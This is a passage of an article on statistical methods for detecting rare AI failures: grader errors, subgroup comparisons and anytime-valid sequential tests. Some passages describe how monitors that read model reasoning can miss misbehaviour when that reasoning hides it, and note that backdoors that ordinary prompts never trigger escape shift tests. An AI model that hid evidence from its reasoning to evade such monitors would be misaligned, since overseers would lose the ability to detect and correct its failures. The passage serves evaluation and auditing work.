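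Finding a new kind of failure also requires more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a type that occurs 2.86 times per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new type in GPT-5.4's conversations. If the audit is as sensitive as they assumed, this supports an upper limit of about 2.86 per 100,000 on the rate of each possible type. The evidence for that sensitivity is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was relatively common.

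### Tests with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to make a decision about a single category.

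The average hides a large difference between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats (about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages), so a new version could become much less reliable at longer tasks or tasks that use tools without a clear change in a WildChat test.

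Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A grader can hardly detect concealed uncertainty if the uncertainty appears only in the reasoning.

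### When false alarms outnumber failures

Let t be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is

s · t + f · (1 − t).

Suppose the old version fails once in 100,000 uses, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Per 100,000 answers, the expected flags are:

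| Version | Real failures | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| New version that fails twice as often | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| New version that fails equally often but causes 10% more false alarms | 1 | 11 | 12 |

When the failure rate doubles, the grader flags only about 9% more conversations. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling therefore requires about 18 million conversations per version, compared with 2.3 million with a perfect grader.

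The last row is a worse problem, because more conversations can't solve it. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers from the old version and 1.1 in 10,000 from the new one, the result looks the same as a doubled failure rate, and a larger sample only makes this false difference more statistically significant. A small change in the new version's style, such as longer answers or more frequent warnings about dangerous topics, could change the false-alarm rate by 10%.

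Even if the same model grades both versions, it may make more errors on one than on the other. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 Thinking to compare 15 models from four companies, and they acknowledge that it may favour other OpenAI models. When they replaced it with OpenAI's o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Since both graders come from OpenAI, this doesn't rule out a shared bias. Human reviewers who don't know which model wrote an answer would be a better check.

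### Auditing the grader

A reviewer can correct the flagged rate by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged answers. If F is the share of answers that the grader flags, v the share of audited flags that are real failures, and m the share of audited unflagged answers that are failures, the corrected failure rate is

F · v + (1 − F) · m.

The evaluator has to audit each version separately, because v and m may differ between them.

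Checking the flags takes little work when failures are rare. In the example, 1 million conversations with each version would give about 110 flags for the old version and 120 for the new one. Comparing those counts gives a one-sided p-value of 0.28. If reviewers check all 230 flags and confirm 10 real failures for the old version and 20 for the new, comparing the confirmed failures gives a p-value of 0.049.

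Unflagged answers are much harder to audit. If reviewers check 10,000 of them and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 missed failures per 100,000, which is 30 times the old version's true rate. If they find one failure, the estimate for that version jumps from 1 per 100,000 to about 11. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on answers that were nearly flagged, or that a more sensitive grader flagged, and weighting the results to account for how likely each answer was to be audited. They still need to check some of the other answers at random, because a grader may score some kinds of failure as perfectly safe.

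If reviewers audit only the flags, they have to assume that the grader catches the same share of both versions' failures. In the example, the confirmed counts of 10 and 20 suggest a ratio of 2. If the grader caught 90% of the old version's failures and 45% of the new version's, the estimated ratio would be 4. If those rates were reversed, it would be 1.

Such differences are plausible for recent models. The monitor that graded GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol relied on their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, but this gap would reflect no real improvement if the share of failures the monitor detected was less than about 47% as large for Astra as for Sol.

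An audit could test this because these failures are common enough to find, closer to one in 1,000 tasks than one in 100,000. Suppose Sol and Astra each had 73 failures, and the monitor caught all of Sol's but missed 39 of Astra's. A random sample of 10,000 of Astra's unflagged tasks would then contain about seven failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 0.1%.

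## What changes when many subgroups are compared or results are checked repeatedly?

The coin-toss test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the evaluator chooses one comparison beforehand and makes it once. Evaluators often compare dozens of groups and focus on the one with the most failures, and they may repeat the test every day after a release. Either practice can raise the chance of a false alarm far above 5%.

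### How chance creates a worst group

Suppose an evaluator divides users into 100 groups, for example by language. All the groups have the same failure rate, and the evaluator tests each on enough conversations to expect one failure. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the chance of four or more failures in any one group is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019.

About two groups will have four or more failures, and about 37 will have none. The chance that at least one group reaches four is 85%. If one does, a report on the worst group will show a failure rate at least four times the average, even though every group has the same true rate.

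The simplest safeguard is to choose the group with one sample and test it with a fresh one. The second test needs no correction, because the evaluator makes a single comparison and chose the group before seeing the new data. In this example, the worst group would be expected to have only one failure in the second sample. However, the first sample can easily miss a dangerous group, because a group with three times the average rate has only a 35% chance of reaching four failures.

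### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm, α, by the number of comparisons, k. If each comparison is tested at level α/k, the chance of any false alarm is at most k × α/k = α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. This bound holds even when groups overlap.

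With 20 comparisons, the 5% significance level becomes 0.25% for each. If the old and new versions have equal exposure in every group, a result of 0 failures against 5, with a one-sided p-value of 1/32 (3.1%), is no longer significant. The smallest significant result is 0 against 9 (1/512, or 0.20%), since 0 against 8 gives 1/256, or 0.39%. With 100 comparisons, the smallest is 0 against 11, and with 1,000 it is 0 against 15.

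The correction can be milder when failures are rare, because groups with very few failures cannot cause a false alarm. In 1990 Robert Tarone proposed correcting only for the comparisons that have enough failures to reach significance. If only four of the 20 groups have seven or more failures across both versions combined, the evaluator can test those four at 5% / 4 = 1.25%, and a result of 0 failures against 7 is significant at that level.

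Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An evaluator who is only choosing which groups to investigate may accept a few false leads. They can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most α × i/k. It then flags the groups with the i smallest p-values.

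Suppose four of 20 groups have 0 failures against 7, and none of the others has a p-value below 5%. Each of the four has a p-value of 0.78%, so Bonferroni flags none of them. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four because its threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 5% × 4/20 = 1%.

The correction can leave most of a study's significant results no longer significant. *StakeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models understand what people with money at stake write about markets, tested 116 combinations of model and data. In one of its tests, 25 combinations were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about six. Only five were still significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Some of the other 20 may be real effects, but there is no way to tell which from these data.

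### When a group is small

If a group has no failures in 2,000 conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 670 on its failure rate. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, the group's rate could be about 15 times as high. If 100 groups all have this result and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold at once, each limit rises to about 1 in 260.

The most direct remedy is to oversample the group. Showing that its rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of all traffic would need about 1.5 million conversations to include that many from the group. Oversampling assumes that the extra conversations are a random draw from the group's real use, which may not be true if the evaluator writes or buys them.

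Oversampling a small group also makes the overall rate less precise. The evaluator has to weight each group's rate by its share of traffic. If half of a 100,000-conversation test goes to a group with 2% of traffic, the overall rate is only about as precise as one from 52,000 random conversations.

A hierarchical model needs no extra data, because it borrows information from the other groups. It treats the groups' failure rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the groups together. If the common distribution is a gamma distribution with shape s and mean s/m, the estimate for a group with x failures in n conversations is

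(x + s) / (n + m).

The model in effect adds s failures and m conversations to every group's record.

Suppose the values estimated from the other groups are s = 2 and m = 20,000, for an average rate of 1 per 10,000. One group has 4 failures in 2,000 conversations, a raw rate of 20 per 10,000. The model's estimate for that group is 6/22,000, or 2.7 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.3. If the group had four failures only by chance, as in the example of 100 equal groups, it was right to move the estimate towards the average. But if the group's true rate is 20 per 10,000, the estimate is less than a seventh of the true rate, and the interval doesn't contain it. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses only the group's own data, runs from about 5.5 to 51 per 10,000.

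The model assumes that there is no prior reason to expect the group to differ from the others, and that the common distribution allows for outliers as extreme as the real ones. An evaluator looking for a dangerous exception has reason to doubt the second assumption. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate than raw ones, but favours confidence intervals because they allow statistical and ethical judgments that the Bayesian estimates do not. Reporting a group's exact interval beside its pooled estimate would show how much of the reassurance comes from other groups' data.

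### When the overall rate falls but every group's rate rises

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison of totals points one way and the same comparison within every group points the other way. In this example, users give the new version fewer long tasks, which fail more often than short chats:

| | Old version: failures / conversations | Rate per 100,000 | New version: failures / conversations | Rate per 100,000 |
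|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 10 / 500,000 | 2 | 36 / 900,000 | 4 |
| Long tasks | 200 / 500,000 | 40 | 60 / 100,000 | 60 |
| All | 210 / 1,000,000 | 21 | 96 / 1,000,000 | 9.6 |

The overall rate falls by more than half, and the coin-toss test on the totals gives a p-value below one in a billion. But the new version fails twice as often in short chats and 1.5 times as often in long tasks. With the old version's even mix of short chats and long tasks, the new version's overall rate would have been 32 per 100,000.

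A stratified exact analysis, the same calculation that combined the lidocaine trials, compares the versions within each group before adding up the evidence. The short chats had 46 failures in total, and the new version handled 900,000 of the 1.4 million conversations. If the versions were equally reliable, we would expect the new version to have 29.6 of those failures. It handled one sixth of the long tasks, which had 260 failures, so we would expect it to have 43.3 of them. In total, the new version had 96 failures compared with 72.9 expected, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0007.

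This method can test whether the versions differ in any group without assuming anything about the size of the difference, but an interval for the combined ratio still assumes that the ratio is the same in every group. If the new version is better for some groups and worse for others, the differences can cancel out.

Both sets of rates in the table are correct. The overall rates describe how often users met a failure. But if users stopped giving the new version long tasks because it handled them badly, that weakness partly explains its lower overall rate.

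### What subgroup audits have found

Results can vary widely within one system. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) compared a language-model system's output with human annotations of 81 medical notes. The system extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories, so there were 2,268 comparisons. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% by category.

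The worst result, 58% agreement, is too low to be explained by picking the lowest of 28 categories. It means 34 disagreements in 81 notes. If the true agreement in that category were 83%, the minimum the researchers set for their tests, the chance of so many disagreements would be below one in a million. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because even with 81 agreements out of 81, the true error rate could be up to 3.6%, or 7.5% if the limits have to hold for all 28 categories at once. The audit gives no direct evidence about rare failures or unequal treatment, because the errors are common and the categories are kinds of information, not groups of patients.

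*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) proposes a distribution-free method for auditing many overlapping groups. It measures each group's disparity, meaning the group's average on some measure minus a target such as the average for everyone. To find limits that hold for all the groups together, the auditor draws bootstrap samples from the observed records. For each sample, the auditor calculates how far every group's disparity moves from its original value, adjusts for group size and keeps the largest movement. The 95% quantile of these largest movements sets the margin of error for all the groups. Because the method accounts for overlap between groups, its limits can be tighter than Bonferroni's.

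One way to flag groups with a disparity above some tolerance is to calculate a p-value for each group and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This has been proven to control the false discovery rate in large samples for yes-or-no outcomes, even if the groups overlap.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. The groups combined race, sex and age (the paper reports 58 groups in one place and 48 in another). The auditors looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

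These guarantees hold only in large samples. In one simulation, 90% confidence limits held for all groups at once 84% of the time with 100 observations and 90.5% of the time with 1,600. The proof for flagging also assumes that each group's size and variance are bounded away from zero, but the variance of a rare failure is close to zero.

For example, suppose we expect one failure in each of 100 groups at the average rate, and one group has eight. The exact p-value is about one in 100,000, low enough to flag the group after any of the corrections above. The resampling method gives about 0.009, because it estimates the uncertainty from the eight observed failures instead of the one expected. If no other group stands out, that is too high for Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, which would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. If no group has a failure, the method estimates zero uncertainty.

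*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie et al., 2026) avoids resampling by reweighting the observed records to find which disparities are consistent with the data. This is several orders of magnitude faster than resampling, and its actual coverage was closer to the stated confidence level in simulations. But reweighting cannot give weight to a failure that the records don't contain, and the theory again requires variances bounded away from zero. For rare failures, an auditor can instead run exact tests on the counts and correct for multiple comparisons with Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg.

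Even a sound audit describes only the model it tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that evidence from a fairness audit stops being valid when the provider replaces the model, even if the bias persists. Auditors therefore have to test again, and repeated testing creates its own multiple-comparisons problem.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Suppose two versions are equally reliable and the evaluator repeats the one-sided coin-toss test after every failure, stopping at the first p-value of 5% or less. The test can first give a false alarm at the fifth failure, with probability 3.1%. If it doesn't, it can still give one later, when the failures split 1 to 7, 2 to 9, 3 to 10 and so on. The total chance of a false alarm is 7.9% by the 13th failure and 9.9% by the 20th. With no limit on the number of failures, a false alarm is certain eventually.

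When results are checked repeatedly, each test is valid on its own, but the evaluator has many chances to reach significance by chance and stops the first time it happens, so no later data can correct the mistake. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after every observation, a common way to monitor language models. On two sets of data streams in which nothing had changed, the test gave false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams.

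An evaluator who plans exactly 20 checks can use a Bonferroni correction, but it is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their data. The correction also doesn't cover a 21st check.

### A running measure of evidence

An e-value is a measure of evidence that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2022), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, construct one for two streams of yes-or-no outcomes. In the simplest case, the evaluator takes one new conversation from each version at a time. Before looking at the results, the evaluator guesses a failure rate for each version, θ_old and θ_new, and calculates their average, θ₀. The e-value for the pair is

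[P(old result, if the rate is θ_old) × P(new result, if the rate is θ_new)] / [P(old result, if the rate is θ₀) × P(new result, if the rate is θ₀)].

Suppose the guesses are 3 failures per 100,000 for the old version and 9 for the new one, so that θ₀ is 6. If only the new version fails, the e-value is about 9/6 = 1.5. If only the old one fails, it is about 3/6 = 0.5. If neither fails, it is less than 1 by about one part in a billion, so almost all the evidence comes from the failures. The evaluator multiplies the e-values as they arrive:

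| Failure | Version that failed | Multiply by | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | New | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2nd | New | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3rd | Old | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 4th | New | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 5th | New | 1.5 | 2.53 |

The product works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the new version being worse. If the versions are equally reliable, the game is at best fair. To prove this, let p be the failure rate they share, let d be half the difference between the two guesses, and let c = p/θ₀ − (1 − p)/(1 − θ₀). The old version's part of the e-value averages 1 − dc and the new version's part averages 1 + dc. Their results are independent, so the e-value averages

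(1 − dc)(1 + dc) = 1 − d²c²,

which is never above 1, whatever the value of p.

A gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. More generally, Ville's inequality states that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who rejects equality when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often they check or why they stop. Evaluators can also multiply e-values from separate tests of the same hypothesis, even if the first result prompted the second test.

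The two versions can receive unequal traffic. If the new version gets one conversation in ten, the evaluator can use blocks of nine old conversations and one new one, with θ₀ as the weighted average. The evaluator must fix the size of each block before that block begins.

### What the freedom to stop costs

After 10 failures by the new version and 3 by the old one, the product is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5³ = 7.2. This is well below 20, although an exact test planned for a single check of the results gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046.

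If the new version truly fails three times as often, the planned test needs a total of 23 failures for 80% power. With e-values, the evaluator needs about 24 on average but must be willing to continue to about 35 for the same power. In simulations, Turner and colleagues similarly found that the average sample size was close to what Fisher's exact test would require, but the maximum an evaluator had to plan for was higher.

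A wrong guess can make the test much weaker, though it does not increase false alarms. If the true ratio is 1.5, a bet on a threefold increase tends to lose money. Turner and colleagues therefore update the guesses after each block, starting from a default that favours neither version. When failures are rare, the default method's guess for the new version's share of the failures is close to

(new failures so far + 0.18) / (all failures so far + 0.36).

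This detects a change in either direction. With no failures in the old version, the e-value needs six in the new one to reach 20, and a planned two-sided test also needs six. With three failures in the old version, the planned test needs 12 in the new one and the e-value needs 17. With three failures in the old version and 10 in the new one, the product is only 0.83, slightly below its starting value.

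The Swedish SWEPIS trial shows why this freedom can be worth the drawbacks. It compared inducing labour at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42 weeks. The researchers stopped early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it falsely assumes that they had fixed these group sizes in advance. The default e-value for 0 against 6 is about 22, so the researchers could have used it to justify stopping at the same point and kept its error guarantee.

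*Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the method to hypotheses other than equality, including a stated difference or ratio. An evaluator can therefore check repeatedly whether a new version stays within a non-inferiority margin. The values that the test has not rejected form an anytime-valid confidence interval, which remains valid however often the evaluator looks. For 3 against 10 failures with equal exposure, the default method's 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 54, compared with 0.86 to 19 for a single planned look.

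### Detecting a change in a deployed model

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave an early application of testing by betting to language models. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates every answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches which scores distinguish the versions. Its output always lies between −1/2 and 1/2. For each new prompt, the evaluator multiplies the running product by

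[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest average value of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that the evaluator will accept, whichever permitted network is used. If the change is within tolerance, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the product again does not grow on average.

The researchers tested the method by removing the safety training from three models in stages. The method detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, with up to 2,000 prompts per test and no tolerance. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

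Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. Its tolerance, ε, also makes it unsuitable for rare failures. In one experiment they set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Suppose a new version gives a disastrous answer once in 300 uses and is otherwise unchanged. Because φ can differ by at most 1 between two scores, the average moves by at most 1/300, or 0.0033, which is within the tolerance however bad the answers are.

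Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) extend the approach to many groups in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. They keep a separate running product for each group and compare ways of combining the products. With 20 groups at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction requires one group's product to reach 20/0.05 = 400. With the default e-value above, reaching 400 takes a split of 0 failures against 11.

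Averaging the 20 products and waiting for the average to reach 20 is never slower than Bonferroni, because a single product of 400 is enough to bring the average to 20. Multiplying the products works better when many groups have slightly worse results. If all 20 products are 1.2, their average is 1.2, but multiplying them gives about 38. But if one product is 400 and the other 19 have fallen to 0.5, multiplying them gives less than 0.001. Bharti and colleagues combine the two approaches in a balanced test that is about as fast as Bonferroni when few groups differ and much faster when many do. Rejecting the combined hypothesis shows that at least one group has a problem, but not which one.

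A change in the judge model, which does the grading, can also cause an alarm. *Who Drifted* monitors the judge with a separate e-process, a running measure of the same kind. This e-process kept false alarms within their limit and detected small changes in the judge's leniency that a conventional method mostly missed.

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose each new case after seeing the previous results, so the search can focus on groups that seem to be failing. They test the hypothesis that every group making up at least 5% of inputs meets a required standard. Because the search may need time to find a bad group, the most powerful version of their test spreads its initial betting stake over many possible starting points, so that early losses cannot use it all up. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the failing group needed as few as 15 to 25 observations. An audit that finds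 nothing is evidence of reliability only if its search was good enough to find a failing group.

Those numbers depend on failures being common. Suppose the standard is one failure in 10,000 conversations and the auditor suspects a group that fails once in 1,000. Each failure then multiplies the running product by 10, and each success reduces it by about 0.09%. Reaching 20 takes between 2,000 and 3,000 conversations on average, even though the auditor suspected the right group from the start.
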